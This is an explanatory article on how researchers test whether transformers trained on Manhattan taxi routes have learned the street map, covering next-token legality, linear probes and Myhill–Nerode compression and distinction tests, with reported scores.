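# Testing whether a next-token sequence model has learned a city's street map

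## The question, the city and the models

A sequence model is a computer program that predicts the next symbol in a string. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind, but the symbols don't have to be words. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote taxi rides through Manhattan as lists of compass directions, trained sequence models on them, and asked whether the models had learned the city's street map, which was not in the training data.

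Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the map. The models chose a legal next turn almost every time, but the map drawn from one model's routes had streets pointing in impossible directions and streets passing over other streets. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal workings of that same model, with the same weights, and reported a faithful map inside it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "learning the map" means and which tests are relevant.

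### Tokens, transformers and world models

A token is the unit in which a sequence model takes in and puts out its data. In ordinary text it is a word or a piece of a word. In the taxi rides it is the name of an intersection, a compass direction, or a marker that ends the ride. Next-token prediction is the training task: the model receives the first t tokens of a sequence and returns a probability for each token that could follow. Training compares those probabilities with the token that really came next, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behavior) to make the average of

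−log p(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t)

as small as possible. The expression is zero when the model gives the true next token a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero. No other signal enters. The taxi models got no credit for reaching a destination and no special penalty for an illegal turn.

To produce a whole ride, a program repeatedly picks a token from the model's predictions, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token every time, while sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities.

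All the taxi models are transformers, the neural-network design behind most current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into the vector at the current one, and a second operation transforms the result. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The intermediate vectors are the model's internal activations. Training starts from random parameters, so at first the activations encode nothing useful about the city.

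*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) loosely defines a world model as an internal predictive model of how the world works. Engineers have long built world models deliberately. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes an early one by the computer scientist Schmidhuber, which paired a controller with a separate module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The survey also notes that a world model can leave out most of the world, as long as it represents what prediction and control require. A street map, for example, omits buildings and traffic lights but is still enough for giving directions.

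An implicit world model is a model of the underlying world that forms among a network's parameters without anyone building it. The designers supply only sequences and the next-token task, and if a world model forms, it does so because it helps with the predictions. A single map with under ten thousand streets accounts for every one of many millions of taxi rides, which is a decent reason to expect a world model in this case. But a network may also do well by collecting surface statistics, a long list of correlations between tokens that reflects nothing of the process behind them. Teoh and colleagues add an argument specific to transformers. Attention lets the network look up any earlier token at every step, so training it to predict the next token well does not force it to condense the past into a compact summary such as "the taxi is now at this corner".

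### From chess and Othello to taxis

The dispute is hard to settle using ordinary language, because nobody can write down the exact state of the world that a paragraph describes. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) chose chess for this reason in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. Anyone can compute the position from the moves so far and check whether a predicted move is legal.

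They wrote each move as a starting square followed by an ending square, which gave a vocabulary of 77 tokens, and trained transformers on up to 200,000 games. This notation makes it possible to test whether the model can predict legal moves. If a game has left a white bishop on f1, the model can be given the moves so far and then the token f1, and its next token should be a square the bishop can move to. It would be wrong to answer g1, because bishops only move diagonally, or g2 if another white piece is there. With the full training set, the model predicted a legal square 97.7% of the time when the prompt gave the piece that the player really moved next, and 91.9% of the time when it gave some other movable piece. With 15,000 games, the figures were 74.0% and 65.5%. A version whose attention reached back only 50 tokens did worse at every training size, even though the legal moves depend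 on the current position, which fits the worry about lookups but doesn't prove it.

The chess study examined only the model's outputs. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) examined the internals of a model trained on Othello, a simpler board game. The model's vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and its training data included 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorizing whole games could not explain this result, because the error rate on ordinary games rose only to 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

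Li and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's activations as input and predict some fact about the world, here whether a square is empty, black or white. The best nonlinear probe erred on 1.7% of squares, compared with more than 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. A probe shows only that the information is present, so they also edited the activations until the probe's output was a board with one disc changed, and checked whether the predicted moves followed the altered board. The moves did follow it, with an average of 0.12 wrongly included or omitted per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Linear probes, the simplest kind, failed in this study, with error rates above 20%, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that the network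 represents a closely related form of the board linearly.

Vafa and colleagues extended the approach from board games to city streets. They start with a thought experiment about building a navigation tool. The usual method is to survey every street and run a search algorithm on the resulting map. The alternative would be to collect turn-by-turn directions from many trips and train a sequence model on them, which would provide a map and a route planner without a survey. In Manhattan, one can check whether the second method produces a map, because the true street map exists as data.

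A city also has the advantage over a board game that people can draw it. The positions of chess or Othello form an immense branching structure with no natural picture, whereas the places a taxi can be form a map that people already know how to read, and an error in it is visible as a street that runs the wrong way. Othello has a few rules that apply everywhere on the board. Manhattan's grid has some regularity, but which streets leave a corner depends largely on the corner, so a model has to learn thousands of local facts from the rides.

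### The street graph

The true map is a graph, meaning a set of points and the connections between them. Vafa and colleagues built it with OSMnx, a software library for street networks. Its 4,580 nodes represent intersections, and its 9,846 edges represent streets between neighboring intersections. Every edge runs one way, so a two-way street counts as two edges. Each edge has a length and one of eight compass labels: N, NE, E, SE, S, SW, W or NW.

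No two streets leaving an intersection have the same direction label, so an intersection and a direction together identify at most one street. A turn is legal if that street exists; otherwise, the model has made an off-graph move. Intersections have about 2.15 outgoing streets on average and never more than four.

Two nodes of the graph can stand for the same real crossing. In the graph, the legal turns depend only on the current node, but in real traffic they can also depend on where the driver came from. For example, a driver coming from the south may be allowed to turn left where a driver coming from the east is not. Vafa and colleagues therefore represent such a crossing as two nodes, one for each way of arriving, with different streets leading out of each.

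Manhattan is too big to work through by hand, but the smaller city below follows the same rules. It has six intersections, in two rows one unit apart, and seven one-way streets.

```
1 → 2 → 3
↑   ↓   ↓
4 ← 5 ← 6
```

A taxi at 1 can only go East, to 2. At 2 it can go East to 3 or South to 5. Every other intersection has one exit: 3 leads South to 6, 6 leads West to 5, 5 leads West to 4, and 4 leads North to 1. A ride from 1 to 4 might be written "1 4 E S W end", which gives the origin, the destination, three directions and an end token. The ride "1 4 E E S W W end" is also legal but takes a longer route. The ride "1 4 E N end" contains an off-graph move, since no street leads North from 2.

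Turn restrictions are easy to add to the sketch. Suppose the city opened a street leading South from node 5, but only for taxis arriving from node 2. Node 5 would then have to become two nodes. One would serve taxis from 2 and have exits West and South, and the other would serve taxis from 6 and have only the West exit.

### Rides as the language of an automaton

Because the rules are fixed and the number of situations is finite, a deterministic finite automaton can describe all legal rides exactly. It consists of a finite set Q of states, an alphabet Σ of tokens, a transition function δ, a start state q₀, and a set F of accepting states. The automaton reads a sequence one token at a time, and δ takes the current state and the token and returns the next state. It is deterministic because a given state and token always lead to the same next state.

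For taxi rides, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination. The current intersection determines which turns are legal. The state must include the destination because the end token is legal only there. In the small city, the ride "1 4 E S W end" passes through the states (1, 4), (2, 4), (5, 4) and (4, 4), and finishes in a special end state. An off-graph move, or an end token anywhere but the destination, sends the automaton to a reject state it cannot leave. Vafa and colleagues count every state except the reject state as accepting, so an unfinished ride is valid if every token so far is legal.

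The beginnings "1 4 E S" and "1 4 E E S W" differ in length and in the streets they use, but both put the taxi at 5 with destination 4, which is the state (5, 4). Exactly the same continuations are legal after both, because the state contains everything about the past that matters for legality.

A ride may end when it reaches its destination, but it can also continue. For example, the ride "1 5 E S W N E S end" reaches its destination, intersection 5, after two moves. It then circles the block and stops on the second visit, and every step is legal.

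The small city has 6² + 1 = 37 accepting states, one for each pair and one for the finished ride. Manhattan has 4,580² + 1 = 20,976,401. These counts exclude the start of a ride, before the automaton has read both the origin and the destination. The destination never changes during a ride, so the automaton amounts to 4,580 copies of one street graph that differ only in where the end token is legal. A model with one map and a record of the destination would therefore represent the whole automaton.

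The model never receives the state, however. Each ride names its origin and destination intersections, and after that come only directions. Rides require 4,589 distinct tokens (4,580 intersection names, eight directions and the end token). The names are arbitrary symbols without coordinates, so the model can learn which intersections are neighbors only from the rides. To track the taxi's position, it has to work it out from the origin and the directions.

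### What recovering the map can mean

On one reading, a model has recovered the map if its outputs allow exactly the legal routes. Vafa and colleagues make this their formal definition. Write L^W(q) for the set of token sequences that the automaton W permits from state q, and L^m(s) for the set of sequences that the model m can generate after a beginning s. The model recovers W if

L^W(q) = L^m(s)

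for every accepting state q and every beginning s that leads to q. The equation cuts both ways: the model must generate nothing illegal, and it must be able to generate everything legal. A transformer gives every token at least a sliver of probability, so in practice a token counts as permitted only above a threshold, which Vafa and colleagues set at 0.01 for their main tests. They also prove that a model meets the definition if and only if, after every valid beginning, the set of tokens it permits next is exactly right. This holds for perfect models. What a nearly perfect score on next tokens is worth is another matter, and the first checks in the next section turn on it.

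The definition requires a model to allow every legal route, so a model can fail it without making any mistake about its training data. Suppose a model has learned only from shortest routes and is given a ride from 1 to 4 in the small city. At intersection 2 the shortest route goes South, so a perfect predictor of shortest routes puts all its probability on South and none on East. It fails the definition because East is also a legal turn. Toshniwal and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in chess. When they took as many of the model's top-ranked squares as there were legal ones, only 85.6% of those squares were legal. They attributed this to training on real games, in which players choose sensible moves and not just any legal move. A failure under this definition can therefore reflect habits learned from the training routes as well as gaps in the model's knowledge of the streets.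 Random routes remove most of this difficulty because they eventually take every available street.

On a second reading, the question is whether the model's outputs imply a map, meaning a single graph over the city's intersections that can account for the rides the model generates. Such a map could be coherent but wrong, like an out-of-date street atlas, which would be a very different failure from having no consistent map at all. When the model generates a move that is not in the true street graph, the token gives a compass direction but not where the supposed street ends, so the map-drawing algorithm needs a rule for choosing the endpoint. Vafa and colleagues describe the reconstruction as an open-ended problem. Any map drawn this way depends on both the model's rides and the algorithm's rules.

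The third reading looks for a map in the model's internal states rather than its outputs. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines this idea precisely. It splits the network's computation at some layer into a first part f₁, which turns the input into activations, and a second part f₂, which turns the activations into an output. The activations contain a model of some aspect of the world if a simple function g, applied to them, gives the same result as a direct description of that aspect. For the taxi, the aspect could be the current intersection and g a linear probe. The function g must be simple because a complicated enough one could compute the intersection itself, which would make the definition empty. For the model to count as learned, there must also be no equally simple function that recovers the same fact directly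 from the input.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately ignore how accurate the outputs are. They give the example of a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe position without error from a giant lookup table, though it would be odd to say that it contains a model of the game. Their criteria cover only how states are represented and leave the effects of actions for later work. This is a real gap for streets, because a map must also record where each street leads. Even if the activations encode a map, the model may not use it. To show that it does, an experimenter has to change the encoded position and check whether the next turn changes accordingly, as Li and colleagues did with discs on the Othello board.

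A model can have a map in one of these senses but not in another. A large enough table of rides would satisfy the definition about outputs without containing a map in the third sense. Beckmann and colleagues emphasize the reverse case, in which a model has a good internal map but produces bad routes because it fails to track the taxi's position on it. A bad internal map could also produce bad routes, and the two causes can't be distinguished from the routes alone. Vafa and colleagues set out to measure recovery in the first sense and used a drawing in the second sense to make the failures visible. A finding about the third sense does not by itself overturn either result.

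### Where the rides come from

Vafa and colleagues started with 15 million real taxi rides from January to March 2014, taken from records that New York's Taxi & Limousine Commission released. They matched the latitude and longitude of each pickup and dropoff to the nearest intersection. After they dropped duplicates and everything outside Manhattan, 3,358,737 rides remained. They constructed the turns between pickup and dropoff themselves instead of using the drivers' own routes. They did this in three ways, to see how the kind of route affects what a model learns.

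The shortest-path data comes from running Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a graph, for each pair of pickup and dropoff intersections. Each pair yields one route, so the 2.9 million rides cover about one in seven of the possible pairs. In the small city, every ride from 1 to 4 in this dataset would be E S W, and none would pass through 3.

The noisy-shortest-path data account for the traffic that real drivers meet, and for the concern that a single fixed route per pair might give a model too little to learn from. Vafa and colleagues lengthened each street at random before computing the shortest route, replacing its length W with W + ε, where ε comes from a gamma distribution with shape W and scale 1. The average addition equals the street's own length, so a street of length 100 gains about 100, give or take 10. With lengths of that size, the best route changes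 mainly where two routes were nearly tied. They repeated this for 50 sets of random lengths and removed duplicate routes.

The random-walk data do not use the taxi records. The procedure picks a starting intersection uniformly at random from the whole graph and a length uniformly between 3 and 100, then takes a random street at every intersection until it reaches that length. The last intersection becomes the destination. Such rides double back and go in circles. In 50,000 held-out examples, Beckmann and colleagues found that the destination was a median of nine moves from the origin by the most direct route, although the average ride in this dataset has about 49 directions.

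| Dataset | How the route arises | Training rides | Training tokens | Average tokens per ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Shortest route between a real pickup and dropoff | 2.9 million | 120 million | 41 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Shortest routes under 50 random changes to street lengths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 55 |
| Random walks | Random streets from a random intersection | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 52 |

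The datasets share two rules. Every ride has fewer than 100 directions, so the models are not trained on longer routes. No pair of origin and destination appears in both the training and the test rides, so a model cannot pass the test by repeating a whole ride from memory. The training data may still contain long stretches of a test route, because rides between other places can use the same streets.

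### The models

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers of two sizes on each dataset, starting from random parameters so that the models could not already know about New York from ordinary text. Both sizes follow the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The smaller has 89.3 million parameters, with 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 12 attention heads per layer, which are separate attention operations that run in parallel. The larger has 1.5 billion parameters, with 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 25 heads per layer. Both are small compared with current language models, but the larger has about 150,000 parameters for every street in Manhattan.

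For each dataset they kept the model size that did better on held-out rides, which was the small model for shortest paths and the large one for noisy shortest paths and random walks. The best-known drawn map comes from the random-walk model, which is also the one Beckmann and colleagues later examined most closely.

The kind of route in the training data strongly affects the results, but the three models differ in other ways too. The shortest-path model has about a seventeenth as many parameters as each of the other two and learned from far fewer rides. The noisy-shortest-path and random-walk models share an architecture, so comparing them better isolates the effect of route type, though their amounts of training differ. The noisy-shortest-path model went through its dataset five times, for a total of about 8.4 billion tokens, while the random-walk model went through its larger dataset once,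 for 4.7 billion.

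## First checks: legal next turns and a readable location

Vafa and colleagues began with two checks that earlier researchers had used on board-game models. One tests whether the model's next token is legal, and the other tests whether the current state can be recovered from the model's activations. Both checks are easy to run, and the taxi models do very well on them.

### The next-token test

The evaluator takes rides that the model did not train on and cuts each one off at every point after the destination token. For each shortened ride, the evaluator records the model's most probable next token. The score is the share of these predictions that are legal.

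In the small city, the model makes four predictions on the ride "1 4 E S W end". After "1 4", only East is legal. After "1 4 E", the model gets full credit for either East or South, even though this ride went South. After "1 4 E S", only West is legal, and after "1 4 E S W", the model may end the ride or continue North. The test therefore measures whether the model keeps to streets that exist, not how well it guesses the ride. It is also lenient, because the evaluator supplies the ride's real next token after an illegal prediction, so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions.

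### The current-state probe

The current-state probe is a linear classifier that names the taxi's intersection from the vector in the model's last layer. Given a vector h, it computes a score

w_v · h + b_v

for every intersection v and picks the highest. The evaluator trains the weights w_v and b_v on activations from rides whose positions are easy to work out from the origin and the directions, while the transformer's own parameters stay fixed. For the larger taxi models this takes about 7.3 million weights, 1,600 for each of the 4,580 intersections. The score is the share of positions at which the probe names the right intersection.

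Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's accuracy means little on its own, because probes can extract a good deal even from a network with random parameters. Vafa and colleagues therefore also ran both checks on an untrained transformer. The last column gives the share of fully legal rides when each model generates whole routes by greedy decoding.

| Model | Next-token test | Current-state probe | Valid greedy rides |
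|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | not reported |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 99% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 96% |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 99% |

The untrained score of 0.03 makes the next-token test look harder than it is. An untrained network can rank any of the 4,589 tokens highest, and most of those are intersection names, which are never legal once the ride is under way. A fairer baseline would pick at random from the eight directions, using no knowledge of the city. Manhattan's intersections average 2.15 exits, so such a pick would be legal about 27% of the time (2.15/8). A rule such as "keep going the same way" would presumably do much better in a city of long avenues, though it would fail wherever a street ends.

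The untrained probe score of 0.10 is far above the one in 4,580 expected from blind guessing, because random parameters scramble the origin and the directions but don't erase them. On a perfectly regular grid, a linear probe could work from the raw input alone, since the taxi's coordinates would be those of the origin plus the sum of its moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose a random function as a control for this possibility, and an untrained transformer is one. The jump from 0.10 to above 0.90 is good evidence that training produced the readable location.

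An average over positions can still hide weak spots, because busy intersections count more often. Beckmann and colleagues therefore scored each intersection separately. They matched each activation to the intersection with the nearest average activation, then counted the intersections where this was right at least 90% of the time. The random-walk model met that threshold at 99.6% of intersections, but the shortest-path model did so at only 12.7% and the noisy-shortest-path model at 17.1%. They also used a different way of reading the activations, so not all of the gap comes from the counting. Even so, the two models seem to differ much more than their average scores of 0.91 and 0.99 suggest.

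### Good routes

The models were good at finding routes between held-out pairs of origin and destination. Vafa and colleagues found that 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the true shortest route, and 94% of the noisy-shortest-path model's routes were shortest under one of the 50 sets of altered street lengths.

A model could find the shortest route between two new places without having a map. Test routes can share long stretches with training rides, so a model that had learned which turns usually follow one another on the way to a given destination could do well even if it had not learned the streets that shortest routes rarely use.

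### Exact prediction would settle the question

There is a solid reason to test next tokens: Vafa and colleagues' proof that permitting exactly the right next tokens is equivalent to recovering the map. They call this condition exact next-token prediction. Write m(a | s) for the probability that the model gives to token a after the beginning s. The condition is that, for every accepting state q, every beginning s that leads to q and every token a,

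m(a | s) > 0 if and only if δ(q, a) is not the reject state.

One half of the proof is immediate. If the model and the automaton allow the same continuations of every length, they allow the same continuations of length one, which is exact next-token prediction.

For the other half, let a₁a₂…a_k be any continuation. If it is legal, each token is legal in the state reached by the tokens before it. By assumption, the model gives each of these tokens positive probability, so it can generate the whole continuation. If the continuation is illegal, all the tokens before its first illegal token are legal, so the assumption still applies at that point. The model therefore gives the first illegal token zero probability and cannot generate the continuation. Hence the continuations the model can generate are exactly the legal ones.

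The next-token test checks much less than this condition. It grades only the model's top choice, so a model can pass while ruling out other legal turns. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) calls a model "sound" if its chosen token is legal after every valid beginning, which is a weaker requirement than recovery. The test also covers only a tiny sample of possible beginnings. With 2.15 exits per intersection, there are roughly four million possible 20-turn beginnings from a single origin (2.15^20), while the 1,000 held-out rides for each dataset contain about 50,000 beginnings of all lengths.

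On a strict reading of the test, no model has recovered the map exactly. The scores of 1.00 are rounded, and Vafa and colleagues note that no model was perfect. But nobody expects a neural network to be flawless. People want to know how close the model came, and the proposition doesn't cover near misses.

### Why nearly exact is not nearly recovered

Vafa and colleagues show the problem with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and n rows. Nobody wins, and play continues until the grid is full. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal unless its column is full.

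A model that gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever has happened so far, contains no information about the board. With 1,000 rows, its move is still legal in more than 99% of states. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, and only one of those 1,001 heights is full, so all seven columns are open in (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of states. The model would therefore get a nearly perfect score on a next-token test.

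In Manhattan, though, a random direction is usually illegal, so a model can't get close to 1.00 without some information about where the taxi is. It may not need the exact location. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections by their sets of legal exits and found only 104 different sets, so on average dozens of intersections share each set. In the small city, intersections 5 and 6 both have West as their only exit, so a model that mistakes 6 for 5 still outputs West and passes. The mistake shows up one turn later, when the taxi arrives at 5 and must go West again, but the model places it at 4 and outputs North. The next section covers tests that use longer continuations to look for such errors.

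To predict the legal turns correctly throughout a long ride, a model has to keep track of something close to the true location. A score near 1.00 is therefore much better evidence in Manhattan than in cumulative Connect-4. But a ride has dozens of turns and one illegal turn ruins it, so even a small error rate per turn can ruin many rides.

Take the noisy-shortest-path model, with 96% of its greedy rides valid. Its held-out rides average about 55 tokens. If every token carries the same independent risk p of an illegal choice, then

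(1 − p)⁵⁵ = 0.96,

which gives p ≈ 0.0007, or about 0.07% per token (arithmetic). At that rate the next-token score would be 0.9993, which rounds to 1.00. The 1,000 held-out rides would contain about 40 illegal choices among some 54,500 tokens. A score of 0.996 also rounds to 1.00, and at that rate about one ride in five would fail (arithmetic again). Real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly, so these figures only give the scale.

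Errors may also cluster in situations that the test rides seldom reach. Balogh and Jelasity looked for such situations in chess. On ordinary test games, their models trained on the larger datasets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. Each model then played 1,000 games against an opponent that always picked the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. A model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97.2% of these games.

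A model trained on 16 million human games did better, failing in fewer than 40%. But when Balogh and Jelasity started the games with 20 random legal moves, which took the model away from the positions people normally reach, it failed in 67%, and after 60 random moves in 86%. Taxi rides rarely involve such a hostile opponent, but the result does show that a legality score depends on both the model and the test rides, and may not carry over to other rides.

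The next-token test is also a poor way to compare good models. Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on the random-walk rides in four ways: ordinary next-token prediction, two methods that also predict several tokens ahead, and their own method, which also predicts the model's next hidden state. All four models scored 100% on the next-token test. On whole rides between less familiar pairs of places, validity ranged from 97.0% to 98.7%, and the models differed much more on tests of longer continuations. They call next-token accuracy "a limited diagnostic", which seems right for models this good.

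The next-turn test is still useful for rejecting bad models. A model that scored 0.80 would not have learned the streets, and an evaluator could stop testing it. A score near 1.00 rules out a model that ignores location and produces plausible sequences of directions, but it does not distinguish a complete map from one with many rare errors, or from one that omits the streets the training routes avoid.

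### Present is not the same as used

The probe seems to make up for a weakness of the next-token test, because it distinguishes between individual intersections, even those with identical exits. If it identifies the right intersection 99% of the time on new rides, the model has retained the location. That rules out the simplest version of the claim that the model has learned only surface patterns.

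A low score would be harder to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that the information may be absent or the probe may be too weak to find it. On Othello, for example, linear probes failed but nonlinear ones succeeded.

The more serious limitation is that a high score doesn't show that the model uses the location to choose its next turn. The evaluator trains the probe after the transformer is finished, and nothing in the procedure connects the probe's answer to that choice. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where some property of the sentences had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the models' activations.

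Li, Viégas and Wattenberg explain how a probe can find the location even when the network doesn't use it. The activations might have two parts, one of which contains the location, while the rest of the network uses only the other part. Erasing the location would then leave the network's output unchanged.

The last layer of a taxi model can hold location information that doesn't affect the next turn. The model computes each token's score directly from the last-layer vector, which has 768 or 1,600 numbers. Once a ride is under way, only nine tokens are plausible (the eight directions and the end token), so the choice depends on just nine scores. The rest of the information in the vector could identify the intersection perfectly without affecting the turn. The model may well have used the same information in an earlier layer, but a last-layer probe can't show that it did.

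Balogh and Jelasity found signs of such a disconnect in chess, also with last-layer probes. They examined illegal moves that their models made against an opponent that chose its moves to make the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. For the model trained on 10 million random games, 86% of these moves were illegal even on the board that the probe reported, so the model made them although that board was accurate enough to rule them out. This evidence covers only chess models and one layer, and in Othello, editing the activations did change the predicted moves. Each model therefore has to be tested separately, and finding out whether a readable location guides the taxi models' turns requires causal edits to their internal states.

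## Do routes that meet get the same continuations?

A model that confuses two intersections can still predict a legal next turn, and the mistake may appear only several turns later. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed two tests of longer continuations. The compression test checks whether the model permits the same continuations after two routes that reach the same state. The distinction test checks whether, after routes that reach different states, the model permits the continuations that tell those states apart.

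### The Myhill–Nerode theorem

Both tests draw on a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s. Two beginnings of a sequence are equivalent if adding the same tokens to both always produces either two valid sequences or two invalid ones. According to the theorem, a finite automaton can describe a language if and only if all possible beginnings fall into finitely many groups of equivalent ones. The smallest such automaton has one state for each group.

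For taxi rides, this means that two beginnings that reach the same state allow exactly the same continuations, while two that reach different states differ in at least one. The theorem doesn't limit the length of that continuation, so checking only the next token isn't enough.

In the small city, suppose the destination is intersection 1. The beginnings "2 1 S" and "6 1 W" both put the taxi at 5. From there it can only go West to 4 and then North to 1, where it may end the ride or go around the block again. A model that has recovered the map permits exactly these continuations after both beginnings. If it permitted West-North after "2 1 S" but not after "6 1 W", its output would depend on how the taxi got to 5, even though the streets ahead are the same.

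"3 1 S" puts the taxi at 6, while "2 1 S" puts it at 5. West is the only exit from either place, so the legal continuations first differ at the second turn. West-West is legal only after "3 1 S", and West-North is legal only after "2 1 S".

### Interior and boundary

Vafa and colleagues give names to the two kinds of continuation in this example. The Myhill–Nerode interior of two states q₁ and q₂ is the set of continuations that are legal from both:

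L^W(q₁) ∩ L^W(q₂).

The Myhill–Nerode boundary, written here as B^W(q₁, q₂), is the set of shortest continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂. "Shortest" means that every shorter prefix of the continuation is in the interior, so the last token separates the states. The boundary depends on the order of the two states. For intersections 6 and 5, with destination 1, the interior contains only West, the boundary of 6 against 5 contains only West-West, and the boundary of 5 against 6 contains only West-North.

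An interior can be enormous. In cumulative Connect-4, the disc-dropping game from the previous section, Vafa and colleagues compare two boards with the same legal next moves. The shortest continuation that is legal on only one of them has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves are legal on both. A model that treated the boards as identical would nearly always look right.

A boundary can also be infinite. Suppose two taxis are both at 5, one with destination 1 and the other with destination 4. They can make the same turns forever, and only the end token distinguishes them. "West, North, end" belongs to the boundary, and so does the same ride with any number of extra trips around the block before the end token. An evaluator therefore has to cut the boundary off at some length or sample from it.

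### Precision and recall

The model has a boundary of its own. For two beginnings s₁ and s₂, B^m(s₁, s₂) is the set of shortest continuations that the model permits after s₁ but not after s₂. Two scores compare it with the true boundary. Boundary recall is the share of the true boundary that the model reproduces:

|B^W(q₁, q₂) ∩ (L^m(s₁) \ L^m(s₂))| / |B^W(q₁, q₂)|.

The backslash means "but not in". Boundary precision is the share of the model's boundary that is correct:

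|B^m(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L^W(q₁) \ L^W(q₂))| / |B^m(s₁, s₂)|.

Suppose a model correctly permits West-West after "3 1 S" but not after "2 1 S", and also permits South after "3 1 S" but not after "2 1 S", although no street leads South from 6. Its recall is 1, because it found the only true separating continuation. Its precision is 1/2, because South, one of the two continuations it treats as separating the states, is an off-graph move.

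The distinction test reports precision and recall for pairs of different states. In the compression test, both routes lead to the same state, so there is no true boundary and recall is undefined. Vafa and colleagues set precision to 1 if the model's boundary is empty. Otherwise precision is 0, because nothing in the boundary can be correct.

The compression test needs to be paired with the distinction test because a model could pass it without tracking the state at all. The Connect-4 model that gives every column a probability of 1/7 permits the same continuations after any two sequences of moves. It therefore passes the compression test whenever two sequences lead to the same board, but its distinction recall is 0 for every pair of different boards.

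### The procedure

For the compression test, the evaluator picks a random state (an intersection and a destination) and a random route length. The evaluator then takes two random walks of that length backward from the intersection to get two different routes that end there. The evaluator uses only states and lengths that leave enough room to reach the destination in fewer than 100 moves, and only routes in which the model assigns every token a probability above 0.01.

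The model then generates 30 complete continuations of the first route, using only tokens with a probability above 0.01. The evaluator appends each continuation to the second route and checks whether the model still gives every token a probability above 0.01. The pair fails if any token in any continuation falls below that threshold. More samples could reveal further disagreements but couldn't remove those already found, so Vafa and colleagues describe the score as an upper bound.

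Giving the two routes equal length makes the test fairer to the random-walk model. The random-walk rides have fewer than 100 directions, so a taxi that has made 90 turns must stop soon, and a perfect predictor would treat it differently from a taxi in the same state after ten turns. When the lengths are equal, the rest of a random walk depends only on the current intersection and the destination, so a perfect predictor would pass.

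For the distinction test, the evaluator samples two different states and a route to each. To measure recall, the evaluator lists every continuation of up to five tokens in the true boundary and checks which ones the model permits after the first route but not after the second. To measure precision, the evaluator draws 30 continuations from the model after the first route, finds where the model would reject each one after the second route, and checks the resulting pieces against the street graph. The reported scores are averages over 1,000 pairs of states.

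### The scores

The standard errors are in parentheses.

| Model | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 (0.01) | 0.35 (0.02) | 0.20 (0.01) |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 (0.01) | 0.37 (0.02) | 0.24 (0.01) |
| Random walks | 0.50 (0.02) | 0.99 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| True map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The same models scored 1.00 on the next-token test. The random-walk model separates different states almost perfectly, but for half of the states it gives different continuations to two routes that lead to the same place.

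The results are reproducible. Beckmann and colleagues ran the original code on the same three models and got compression scores of 0.101, 0.054 and 0.524. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a new transformer of the same size on the shortest-path rides. It scored 0.108 on compression, 0.357 on distinction precision and 0.210 on distinction recall, so the low scores are not specific to one training run. The 0.108 may not be strictly comparable, because they describe compression as the share of continuations that clear the threshold, which is a milder rule than failing the whole pair.

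The low distinction scores of the two models trained on shortest routes are weak evidence that they don't know the streets. Even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would score low, and would fail the formal definition, because it rejects legal turns that aren't on the shortest route. It permits only one of the roughly 46 legal five-turn continuations from an average intersection (2.15⁵), so its recall is low. Its precision also falls, because the test counts the legal turns it rejects after the second route as false differences between the states.

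This objection applies less to compression for the shortest-path model. The shortest way from 5 to 1 is the same however the taxi reached 5, so a perfect shortest-path predictor should give both routes the same continuation. But the test routes come from random walks, and a model trained only on shortest routes may never have been trained to continue an indirect one.

The noisy-shortest-path model's compression score of 0.05, the lowest of the three, is easier to excuse. Its training data come from 50 versions of the city with different street lengths, and the turns already taken are evidence about which version produced the ride. Even a perfect predictor could therefore give two routes different continuations from the same state, which makes this score the hardest to interpret. None of these excuses applies to the random-walk model's score of 0.50.

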